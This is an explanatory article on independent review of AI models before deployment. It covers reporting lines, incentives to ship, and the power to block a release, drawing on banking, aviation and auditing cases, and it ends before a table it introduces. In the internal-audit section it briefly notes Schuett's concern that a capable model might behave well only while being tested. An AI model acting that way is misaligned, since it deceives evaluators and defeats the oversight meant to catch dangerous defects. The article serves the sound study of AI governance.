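# Independence of AI model review: reporting lines, incentives and the power to block deployment

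## What model review is and what makes it independent

Model review is the examination of an AI model, before or during use, by people who did not build it. They look for defects and say whether the company may use the model freely, within limits, or not at all. The idea is older than today's AI. US regulators gave banks written guidance on checking their financial models in 2000, and outside auditors have examined company accounts for far longer. AI laboratories apply the idea to general-purpose systems that millions of people may use soon after release. Such a system's defects can include giving practical help with a biological weapon or being ready to act against its operators' instructions.

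A review is independent to the extent that reviewers can reach an unwelcome conclusion, and report it, without interference from the people who want the model released. In a 1993 report on the Space Shuttle's software, a National Academies committee similarly described independence as freedom to work "without interference or restraint", and called it the most misunderstood feature of independent software checking. One source of confusion is that people speak of a team as simply independent or not, when a reviewer can be independent of one group and wholly dependent on another.

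### From finished training to release

Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model and hopes to sell access to it within two months. The release team, which consists of the people responsible for building the model and getting it into use and the managers judged on that work, has a strong incentive to meet that date. Testing the model, reviewing the tests, and deciding whether to release it are separate jobs, and hearing an appeal may be a fourth. Companies often combine them.

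Testers measure how a model behaves. For example, they might try two hundred times to talk it out of its refusals and find that four attempts succeed. The model's builders can often make such measurements better than anyone else because they know the system.

A reviewer interprets the results of attack tests, such as four successes in two hundred attempts. This means asking whether the attackers were skilled and had the time and tools that a determined outsider would have. The reviewer also considers what would happen if a million people tried, and how much of it monitoring would catch. The reviewer then judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and usually attaches conditions, such as a fix before release or a smaller group of users.

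The decision-maker then approves or rejects deployment, and may properly weigh factors a reviewer should ignore, such as revenue or what competitors already sell. A reviewer who thinks the decision is wrong can escalate by taking the disputed finding above the release team, as a last resort to the board.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps these jobs fairly distinct on paper. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other staff comment on weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment goes ahead. Afterwards they send the decision and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects part of the board. Risk Reports come out every three to six months rather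 than with each release, though a significantly more capable model gets its own analysis. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and have a choice of recipients. A reviewer can't use that channel to appeal a decision by the chief executive that they think followed the policy but was wrong.

Other companies divide testing, review and decision-making differently. Under Amazon's rules, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the team that runs the dangerous-capability tests reports any result above the critical threshold to the head of model development, the chief security officer and the lawyers, and senior leadership makes the go/no-go decision. Who reviews the results is much less clear, and the assessment gave Amazon 10 percent on whether it has designated people to advise and challenge management.

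OpenAI (2025) described a Safety Advisory Group that evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership, and a board committee that can delay a release. The advisory group does not make the final decision, and in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group. It also asked Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority. In July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI gave that team's work to senior staff inside existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. No single team now sees all of that work.

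A company can truthfully say that it tested a model extensively even if no one examined the tests, or if the reviewer's opinion could not have changed the outcome.

### Effective challenge

The most useful account of what a reviewer needs comes from banking, in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers know it as SR 11-7 or OCC 2011-12. It was written for quantitative methods used in tasks like approving loans and valuing trading positions, which are much simpler than large language models. But most of its reasoning concerns the people around the model, and that reasoning applies to large language models too.

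The agencies' guiding principle is "effective challenge", which they define as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Under this definition, even an excellent critique is not effective challenge if it changes neither the model nor how it is used.

Effective challenge depends on three conditions:

- **Incentives.** The reviewer needs a reason to look for faults. The agencies expect that reason to be stronger when reviewers stand further from development, and when pay and company culture support criticism.
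- **Competence.** The reviewer needs the technical skill to take the model apart, and also a good knowledge of the business that will use it.
- **Influence.** The reviewer needs to be able to get findings acted on. Influence comes from explicit authority, from standing within the organisation and from the backing of senior managers.

The agencies suggest judging influence by looking for a pattern of actual cases in which the bank changed a model, or restricted its use, because of what validation found. Validation is the banking term for most of what model review covers. An outsider could apply the same test to an AI laboratory.

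Independence helps meet the incentives condition. The agencies write that independence is "not an end in itself" and should be judged by actions and outcomes. They generally want validators who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result of the review. They accept that developers and users may do some validation work best, provided an independent party critically reviews that work and carries out further checks.

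Reviewers need more than knowledge of the model. Business staff who rely on a model know the product well and will question its methods when a result hurts them, but they are less likely to question a result that gives them an advantage. A product manager at an AI laboratory is in a similar position. A model that refuses too many harmless requests will quickly draw complaints, while one that complies too readily may look like a success.

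The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 text in April 2026, with effective challenge still among its principles.

### Independent of whom

A reviewer at an AI laboratory can depend on the builders, on the release team or on the company as a whole.

Independence from the builders means that the reviewer did not make the choices being reviewed. Someone who chose the training data has a reason to defend that choice, and is also likely to miss the same problems they missed when making it.

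Independence from the release team depends on the reporting line, the chain of managers who set a person's work, budget, pay and promotion. A reviewer who never worked on the model may still need the executive who promised its spring release to approve their next promotion.

Independence from the company is harder to get. It requires that the reviewer's income and career not depend on how well the company does, and no employee fully meets that condition. A separate internal safety department can have the other two kinds of independence, but not this one.

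The engineering body IEEE similarly divides independence in software verification into technical, managerial and financial independence, according to NASA's *IV&V Overview*. The two divisions match only loosely, because a company can separate a review team's budget from the project's while the team remains part of the company.

None of these kinds of independence guarantees competence. A retired judge with no ties to the industry could be independent of everybody and still unable to tell a strong test from a weak one. Outsiders are not always independent either, and those who are may lack the access they need. Someone who has only the public chat window cannot see the internal test logs or how the model behaved before safeguards were added. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore defines auditing as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims using "deep, secure access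 to non-public information". The proposal aims to end reliance on companies "grading their own homework".

Some common arrangements test these distinctions.

A safety researcher who helped to train a model is one of its builders, even if her title suggests a reviewer and she cares more about safety than anyone else at the company. Internal auditors have a rule against vouching for activities they are, or recently were, responsible for. The bank agencies would treat her as an important source of information but never as the sole basis for judging the model. She can test the model, explain it and tell the reviewer which part worries her, but somebody else has to sign the review. She could review a different model, though less convincingly if it relies on methods she developed. Anthropic's procedure for Risk Reports assigns the drafting to internal subject matter experts and does not require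 that they had no part in training the model.

A reviewer who owns shares in the company may be fully independent of the builders and the release team, but he is not independent of the company. If a launch would raise the share price, he has a stake in the verdict. How much this affects his judgement is an empirical question, and probably depends on how much of his wealth is in the shares. Anthropic requires that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports have no financial interest in the company. This rule covers the reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the review and anyone above them in their own reporting chain. Family ties, romantic relationships and shared homes with Anthropic staff also disqualify those individuals. A company that pays its staff partly in stock would have few internal reviewers if it barred them from owning shares, so the realistic question for employees is what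 else offsets their financial interest.

A contractor whom the release team picked may well be the least independent of the three, although it looks the most independent on an organisation chart. The release team chose the firm, wrote the scope of work, controls what the firm sees and will decide whether to hire it again. The remedy is to move those powers elsewhere. Since April 2026 Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the choice of external reviewers and to request a review on its own initiative. As an example of reviewers to avoid, the policy gives teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. That standard is hard to meet because the few firms with the necessary skill have the same few laboratories as potential clients.

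### The three lines

Many large organisations divide these roles using the Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The first line consists of the people who run an activity and manage its risks. The second line consists of risk and compliance specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board on whether the whole arrangement works.

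In an AI laboratory, the release team would be the first line and model review would belong to the second. An internal auditor would check whether the review was done on time, whether the reviewers had the skill and standing for it, and whether anyone followed up on their findings, but would not retest the model. The Federal Reserve and OCC want auditors to establish whether validators "have the right incentives to discover and report deficiencies", and they bar auditors who did some of the validation from assessing the overall framework.

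The IIA says second-line specialists are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because they take part in management's decisions. An internal review team can therefore be independent of the release team but not of management as a whole. Internal audit is more independent of management because the board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and can meet the auditor without managers present.

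The label "second line" has also become less informative. The IIA reissued the scheme in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Norman Marks objects that the new wording covers almost anyone who offers expertise, support, monitoring or challenge. He says finance departments and production supervisors might now qualify. By the same reading, a safety engineer who sits on the release team and reports to its head might qualify too.

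Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, looked for high-quality studies of whether the scheme reduces risk and found none. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 percent said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no sign at the time that the big technology companies or the AI research laboratories did. Critics whom he cites argue that second-line staff are too close to the people pursuing profit, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show. Several layers of checking can also leave everyone assuming that someone else has caught the problem. Schuett still thinks the scheme can plausibly work, depending on how a company implements it. That seems fair, but it means the scheme is more a way to assign jobs than evidence that anyone is doing them well.

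### The arithmetic of a stopped release

A definition from auditing helps to show how the conditions combine. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in their field. An auditor's opinion on a listed company goes to investors, who can sell their shares. A reviewer inside a laboratory reports to a decision-maker who may do nothing, so model review needs one more factor:

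**chance that a serious defect stops a release = chance that the reviewer finds it × chance that the reviewer plainly reports it, once found × chance that the decision-maker acts on it, once reported**

Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the three can be multiplied without assuming they are statistically independent. The word "plainly" also matters, because a defect reported on page 140 under "future work" has not usefully reached the decision-maker.

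Take some purely illustrative numbers. A reviewer finds 80 percent of serious defects, plainly reports half of those, and sees action on half of the reports. Out of 100 serious defects, 80 come to light, 40 reach the decision-maker and 20 stop a release:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20

If the laboratory had perfect tests and the reviewer found every defect, the result would rise only to 0.25. Leaving the tests alone and raising the other two factors to 0.9 would give 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so better tests do little for a company that shelves half of what its reviewers report. At a laboratory with poor tests and a fearless, powerful reviewer, improving the tests would help more. Real rates for AI laboratories do not seem to be public.

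Competence mainly affects whether a reviewer finds problems, incentives whether the reviewer reports them, and influence whether anyone acts on them. These factors also affect one another. A reviewer whose findings have repeatedly been ignored will probably word the next one more softly and look less hard for others. If so, more influence would improve finding and reporting as well as action. But it could also make problems harder to find, because a release team has a motive to show less to a reviewer who can block a release it wants.

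The formula doesn't account for false alarms. A reviewer who objected to every release would get a perfect score but be useless, so judging a reviewer fairly also requires separately counting the objections that turned out to be groundless.

Suppose one reviewer has a 0.20 chance of stopping a release over a given defect. If a second reviewer has the same chance and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one stops the release is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.36. If both read the same test logs, which the release team selected, and both write to the same reluctant executive, the chance stays close to 0.20.

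## Reporting lines: whom the reviewer answers to

A second reviewer adds little when both reviewers answer to the same executive, because that executive decides what happens to both reports. The usual remedy is to have reviewers answer to someone else. How much this helps is less settled than its popularity suggests. In April 2026, US bank regulators withdrew most of their detailed advice on it.

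### How a finding softens without a lie

The argument for separate reporting lines starts with a manager's control over the reviewer. He usually sets her budget and calendar, decides which systems she can open, has a large say in her promotion, and reads her report before anyone senior does. If his own success depends on the release date, he is better off with a mild report than a harsh one. The argument assumes that managers in this position will tend to use their control to serve their own interest, often without noticing. If so, the report that reaches the decision-maker will make the model look better than it did to the reviewer.

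Suppose a reviewer asks for three weeks to find out whether a new model can help someone break into a company's network, but her manager's launch calendar leaves eight days. She drops the tests that need an outside expert and writes that the model would "probably" help a moderately skilled attacker. Her manager reasonably asks how she can write "probably" without those tests, so she changes the word to "might". He then moves the paragraph out of the summary, which he reserves for confirmed findings. A conscientious manager could defend each step, but he weakened the finding because it lacked evidence that his own calendar had left no time to gather.

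The more managers a warning passes through, the more likely it is to be softened before it reaches the top. If each manager independently passes on 90 percent of warnings at full strength, then 90 percent get through one manager intact, but only about 66 percent (0.9⁴) get through four. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a reviewer might want a direct route to the board as well as a sympathetic boss.

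Hardly anyone disputes the claim about control, since having control is more or less part of being a manager, but the claim about the manager's interest is weaker. A manager who ships a dangerous model may suffer for it later, so he gains from a mild report only if the harm comes after he has moved on or if nobody traces it back to him. Both seem fairly likely with AI models, because their defects may surface months later in a customer's product.

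The weakest premise is that reviewers soften their findings when the manager who controls them also has an interest in the result. This is a prediction about behaviour, and many managers who could pressure a reviewer don't. Some of the best evidence on it comes from aviation.

### Boeing's delegated safety staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets selected Boeing employees make some safety findings on its behalf. These employees are supposed to judge as the regulator would, but Boeing pays them and sells the aircraft. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people and brought this arrangement under scrutiny.

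The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft included results from a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who answered, 39 percent had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Most respondents perceived no such pressure, and the survey did not measure whether it changed any finding. Still, 39 percent is a high share for people whose whole job is to check the company's work on the regulator's behalf.

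Congress also ordered an outside review. The FAA's expert panel, which reported in February 2024, interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Boeing had by then reorganised the management of its delegated staff. The panel thought the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation, but found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings.

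The record since then is mixed. In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency alleged that, in one of them, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the delegated staff to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the staff member had already concluded that the aircraft did not meet the standards. That same month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. It had renewed Boeing's broader delegation for three years from June 2025.

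The employee in the FAA's allegation worked outside the delegated unit. Someone with a delivery to make can pressure a reviewer without being her manager, though she can more easily refuse a person who has no say over her salary.

### Five places to put a reviewer

Companies can put more or less distance between a reviewer and the release team. The arrangements below run from the closest to the most distant.

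| Arrangement | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer inside the release team | Early and detailed knowledge; builders can fix a defect the same day | The release manager sets the reviewer's pay and workload and can edit the report |
| Separate review team under the same executive | Reviewers have their own manager and don't judge their own work | The executive who promised the release date settles disputes and divides the money |
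| Risk officer under the chief executive | The release executive no longer controls reviewers' budget or careers | The chief executive may want the release just as much, and news of defects arrives later |
| Second-line risk team reporting to a board committee | Bad news has a route past every executive | Directors are part-time and may not follow the technical dispute |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | Somebody checks whether the reviews themselves are any good | Auditors usually look back at reviews and rarely retest the model |

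A risk officer may report to a board committee on paper, but if the chief executive sets her bonus and can dismiss her, the committee mostly just hears her reports. For the fourth arrangement to work, the board has to control her bonus and dismissal as well as receive her quarterly presentation.

Reporting to a senior executive can also partly make up for a review team's lack of separation from model developers. The Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 guidance on bank models said validators should report to someone with enough influence to get problems fixed promptly. That influence could come from title, rank or assigned responsibilities, as well as reporting lines. A small review team under a feared and respected executive may get more done than a separate department whose head has little influence.

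Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains why a board that already hears from a risk officer also needs auditors. The risk officer reports how much risk the company is running, and the chief auditor tells the board how far to trust that report. Non-executive directors depend heavily on what executives choose to tell them, so without an auditor, a risk figure produced by a flawed method could falsely reassure them.

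### The London Whale

JPMorgan's trading losses of 2012 show how much can get past reviewers who do sit outside the business they are reviewing.

The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders had built a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Rivals nicknamed one trader the London Whale. The bank limited such positions using value-at-risk (VaR), here an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on 19 trading days out of 20. In January 2012 the London position helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million.

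A new VaR model offered a way to get back under the limit. The bank's management task force, in its 2013 report on the losses, found that the model's builder had never developed a VaR model before and had asked for more support than he got. He reported to the trader who had told him to build it. The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the investment office, had to approve the model, and the investment office pressed the group to hurry because the limit had been breached. The task force saw some evidence that the group sped up its review, and thought it may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws as a result. The group required only limited back-testing (comparing the model's forecasts with actual results) and approved the model at the end of January.

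Senior management had already acted as though the model would be approved. In a *CIO Task Force Update* filed with US securities regulators in 2012, JPMorgan said that management had temporarily raised the firmwide limit "in anticipation of lower VaR" from the new model. The same filing described the reviewers as an "independent Model Review Group", but rejecting the model at that point would have left the bank's top executives with a breach they had said would soon disappear.

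The lower number duly arrived. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), found that the new model halved the investment office's VaR, from $132 million to $66 million. Part of the drop probably came from a spreadsheet error. To measure how far an estimated default rate had moved, the builder meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

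intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

actual: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

For a rate that rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5 percent, but the one actually used gives 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8 percent. The error halves every movement, so the portfolio looks much less volatile than it is. Staff also had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand. The investment office was supposed to automate this but never did.

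The bank went back to its old model in May, and its average first-quarter VaR figure for the investment office rose from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The trades caused the loss, but the newer model had removed a limit that might have restrained them. Other warnings failed too, and the Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of risk limits in the first four months of the year.

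The task force found that some of the investment office's own risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its traders. Their new chief was still learning the job while the traders built the worst of the positions. This fits the argument for separation well. The Model Review Group's case is harder to reconcile with it, because the group had a separate reporting line and was supposed to be independent, but a deadline still influenced it. Nine months earlier, US regulators had issued guidance telling banks to give validators the authority to challenge a model's users, and to restrict a model with serious deficiencies until someone fixed it.

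### Risk officers with standing

Two studies of many banks give a broader view than one disaster can.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied about seventy of the largest listed US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. The index was based on whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met. They measured danger by tail risk, the average fall in a company's shares on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year.

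Companies with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their shares and operating profits did better. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Cautious banks may both promote their risk officers and take fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which accounts for constant differences between banks but not for changes within one. If a board replaces a reckless chief executive with a careful one, who gives the risk officer a raise and sells the worst assets in the same year, the drop in risk will appear to come from the risk officer's higher standing. Nobody assigned strong risk officers to banks at random, so the study can't settle whether they reduce risk. The index also measures rank and pay more than reporting lines, so a risk officer close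 to the chief executive could score well on it.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) addresses reporting lines more directly. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. The same doubt about cause applies, and the study covers only one crisis. But the two results agree, and together they make it hard to believe that a risk officer's position makes no difference.

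### The case against relying on structure

Reviewers in a separate department know less about a model than the people who trained it. The builders remember which fix they applied in a hurry and which test they never quite trusted, but they mention such things in conversation rather than in the documents reviewers rely on. If the builders come to see the reviewers as opponents, the documents will probably contain less. Builders may also take less care once catching mistakes has become somebody else's job.

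A reporting line separate from management can also put pressure on a reviewer. Norman, Rose and Rose, in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (2010), ran an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. They varied the risk of fraud and whether the auditor would report it to management or to the board's audit committee. When the risk was high, auditors reporting to the committee saw more personal danger in doing so and lowered their assessments of the risk, the opposite of what the standard argument predicts. One plausible reason is that a bad report to the board sets off a much bigger reaction, and the auditor has to keep working with the managers it embarrasses. Auditors judging a written case may not behave as they would at work, but the experiment isolates the effect of the reporting line, which the bank studies could not.

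Structural separation is also harder for small organisations. A laboratory with forty employees may have three people who can properly assess a new training method, and all three probably helped to invent it. If its rules require a structurally separate reviewer, the laboratory will either appoint somebody who doesn't understand the model or make one of the three separate in name only.

Finally, a company can show a regulator an organisation chart with a separate review team far more easily than it can show that the team asked hard questions. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), US banks spent heavily on organisational structures, fixed validation schedules and documentation under the 2011 guidance. Banks complained that examiners applied the guidance more rigidly than its drafters had intended.

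These objections seem right about what structure can't do, but they are weaker as reasons to leave reviewers under the release manager. Moving a reviewer out of the release team loses knowledge mostly because she then sits apart from the builders and talks to them less. The harm in leaving her there comes mostly from the release manager setting her pay and editing her report. A company can therefore have her work beside the builders every day, with full access to their tests, but answer to someone outside the release team who also signs off the wording of her report. She may still grow too fond of her colleagues, so the company would want to move her to another team after a while. Even a forty-person laboratory could do some of this, for example by having a board member decide its reviewer's bonus.

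### What US regulators dropped in April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation made the objection to structure official policy when they replaced the 2011 guidance with a new text, known as SR 26-2. In it, they write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because in 2011 the agencies already wanted banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes, and treated separate reporting lines as one support for it. The larger change is in how much they tell banks about how to achieve independence.

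| Subject | 2011 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Validators generally neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the verdict | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Standing | Comes from authority, stature and support from above; past changes to models are evidence of it | Enough standing and influence "to effect any change" |
| Pay | Tie pay and performance ratings to the quality of validations | No advice on pay; a general mention of misaligned incentives between reporting lines |
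| Power to restrict use | Control staff should have it; validators should be able to take findings higher | No one in particular holds it; limits on use are one possible control |
| Serious defects | Forbid use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the bank fixes them | Adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model "may be warranted" |
| Internal audit | Checks validators' objectivity, competence, standing and incentives | Checks whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective |

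Orrick calls the reduced emphasis on independence a notable shift. The agencies still want effective challenge but have dropped most of the means of achieving it. A bank that already has strong reviewers loses nothing, but in a bank where the head of trading wants weaker ones, the head of validation can no longer cite the agencies' text on her authority.

The agencies have also changed when a bank might use a model before validating it. In 2011 their main example was a lack of data, though control staff could also grant temporary exceptions, subject to limits such as a deadline for finishing the validation. The 2026 example is "an urgent business need", which JPMorgan's investment office would surely have claimed in January 2012. In such cases, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as closer monitoring.

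The agencies state that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the 2026 guidance, although the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick.

The sentence on rigour is correct as a statement about measurement. A thorough review by a badly placed reviewer is better than a lazy one by a well-placed reviewer. But placement can still affect thoroughness, and it is a more practical standard because a board or an outsider can check it before the review begins. Rigour is much harder to see from outside, and sometimes becomes clear only after the model has failed.

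The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, explaining in a footnote that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered. A bank has to use its general risk management practices to work out suitable controls for the excluded systems. The reason for the exclusion is odd, because in 2011 the agencies thought that new models, and new uses of old ones, especially needed extra controls when a bank could not validate them fully. A more charitable reading is that the agencies did not want to apply rules for credit scores to chatbots without considering chatbots separately first. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but such a request imposes no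 duties on banks.

### The British and Canadian rules

Britain and Canada have kept more of the structure. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. One of its five principles requires independent validation that provides continuing and effective challenge. Whoever approves a model must make sure that the bank acts on the validators' recommendations. Each bank must also name a senior manager who is personally accountable for the whole system, so the regulator knows whom to question if a warning was shelved.

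In September 2025, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published a new version of its Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027. The new version applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. It calls for reviewers who are independent of a model's developers, with the depth of review depending on the model's risk.

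From May 2027, a Toronto bank that wants a large language model to help assess loan applications will have to include it in a system of independent review. A New York bank that buys the same model may decide for itself whether to have it independently reviewed, because the model falls outside the US guidance on models. Neither country's rules cover the laboratory that built the model.

### Internal audit at AI developers

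Schuett proposes the most distant of the internal arrangements for the laboratories. In 2024, he concluded from public information that none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee.

He gives several reasons why a developer's own tests may mislead its board. The company may never test for a particular dangerous ability. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who run the tests during training often built the model themselves, and they may play down a worrying result, consciously or not. A sufficiently capable model might behave well only while somebody is testing it.

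Auditors could address each of these. They could examine how the company chooses its tests and compare the list with what other developers run. They could try to predict later results from early ones, which would show how well the tests generalise. They could also sit in when staff discuss a result, question convenient interpretations and, with enough technical skill, test for deception themselves. Schuett would also have auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a developer follows its own safety policy. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards fall short, but a pause would be so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate.

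Schuett concedes that an audit adds friction, and that senior researchers may see it as bureaucratic or fear its findings. His example is GPT-4, which OpenAI spent six months testing and improving before releasing it in 2023. An audit would plausibly have found flaws in some of the risk assessment, and fixing them could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He thinks the delay would have been good for the public and perhaps for OpenAI too.

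He also accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent of them, so he wants outside auditors as a complement. The benefits also depend on who the auditors are, and few people know both auditing and advanced AI. A developer would have to train auditors in AI, or AI specialists in auditing, before methods for such audits existed.

Drawing on research into audits of computer systems, Schuett lists the support of senior management among the things that audit teams need. They also need time and quick answers from the people they audit. This puts auditors in an awkward position, because they depend on the cooperation of the executives who could most easily capture them. A board can hire the chief auditor and protect his salary, but that doesn't ensure research directors will answer his questions quickly.

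The studies he cites link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other industries. Most of them cover ordinary companies with established accounting methods, and no AI developer had tried the arrangement for long enough to study. So his case is that developers should start from practices that other industries have found useful. That is reasonable as long as nobody expects the auditor to stop a particular release. In a yearly audit, the auditor might discover in November that the reviewers had only eight days for their work in March. By then, customers would have been using the model for half a year.

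## How pay, shares and deadlines bias a review

A reviewer who answers to the board may still have her own reasons to want a model released. An incentive to ship is anything that leaves her better off if the model is released on time than if the company holds it back. It need not involve money, and whoever created it may never have thought about reviews. It can affect what she looks for, how she words her doubts and when she raises a finding.

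### Five incentives to ship

The most obvious source of bias is a launch bonus. If a company pays everyone who worked on a product, including reviewers, when it goes on sale, a reviewer has a reason to choose tests she expects the model to pass, and to treat an odd result as noise instead of spending a week investigating it. She can also describe a defect as something to fix after release, which lets her feel she has been honest without risking her bonus.

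Company shares affect a reviewer's incentives over a longer period. If she will hold her shares for five years, a three-week delay hardly matters to her, but a finding that could end a whole product line matters a great deal. The delay matters more if the company is about to raise money or let employees sell. So she may test thoroughly for defects the builders can repair, but put off asking whether the product itself is a mistake. If she does find a flaw in the basic approach, she may describe it as a flaw in the current version only.

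When the release team judges a reviewer for promotion, she softens her own report before anyone asks her to. She learns which phrases make her seem constructive and which make her seem "difficult". She may avoid tests that would embarrass a particular manager, or mention a problem to him informally before reporting it. If he talks her out of reporting it, nobody else learns that she raised it.

A fixed launch date affects even a reviewer with nothing to gain from the launch. When time is short, reviewers drop the slowest tests first, and these may be the ones needed to find rare defects or patient attackers. Findings also become harder to report as the date approaches. A defect found six weeks before launch is a task for the builders, but the same defect found the evening before, when customers are expecting the product, is a crisis. The reviewer will therefore want more proof before reporting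 a defect just as the longest tests produce their results.

Most reviewers also want to stay on good terms with the people they work with. An internal reviewer needs the developers to answer her questions and invite her to meetings, and an outside reviewer needs the next contract. Either may state only her surest objections outright and phrase the rest as questions. Some of this restraint is sensible, because colleagues soon ignore a reviewer who complains about everything, but there is no record of the objections she decided not to make.

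A company can find bonuses, shares and promotion rules in its personnel records and change them, but launch dates and friendships are harder to remove, and few companies would want to remove them.

### From 2 percent to 20 percent

Some invented numbers show how far an incentive can move an honest judgement. Suppose that holding a release costs $10 million and would prevent a defect from causing $500 million of harm. The reviewer doesn't know whether the harm will occur. Holding the release is worthwhile if:

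chance of harm × $500 million > $10 million

This is true whenever the harm is more than 2 percent likely.

Now suppose the reviewer feels the full cost of delay but only a tenth of the harm. This is plausible because the delay would upset people she sees every day, while the harm might fall on strangers years later. She then treats the harm as if it were $50 million, and holds the release only if the chance of harm is above 20 percent.

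Suppose the reviewer estimates an 8 percent chance that the defect will cause harm. The expected harm is $40 million, four times the $10 million cost of delay, but it feels to her like $4 million, so she recommends release. She can report the 8 percent accurately and sincerely call it an acceptable risk. Every defect with a 2 to 20 percent chance of causing harm passes this way without anyone being dishonest.

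The reviewer's threshold depends on the ratio between the cost of harm and the cost of delay as she feels them. If she felt 1 percent of each, she would still set it at 2 percent. If she felt all the harm but only a tenth of the cost of delay, she would set it at 0.2 percent, and would cost the company $10 million to avoid an expected harm of $1 million. Removing every incentive to ship could therefore produce a reviewer who blocks too much.

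Real reviewers rarely do this calculation, and nobody can estimate the probability of many of the harms that worry AI laboratories to within a factor of ten. This uncertainty probably makes the bias worse, because a reviewer could defend an estimate of either 2 percent or 20 percent from the same evidence.

### Paying loan officers to say yes

Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), ran an experiment on how pay affects scrutiny. They recruited about two hundred working loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience. The officers judged real applications for small-business loans that a bank had already processed, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. In each session, an officer reviewed four good loans, one that had gone bad and one application the bank had turned down. The researchers randomly assigned the pay scheme for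 each session and collected more than 14,000 decisions.

The table gives the pay for each decision in rupees. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how likely repayment must be before an officer who cares only about money should approve.

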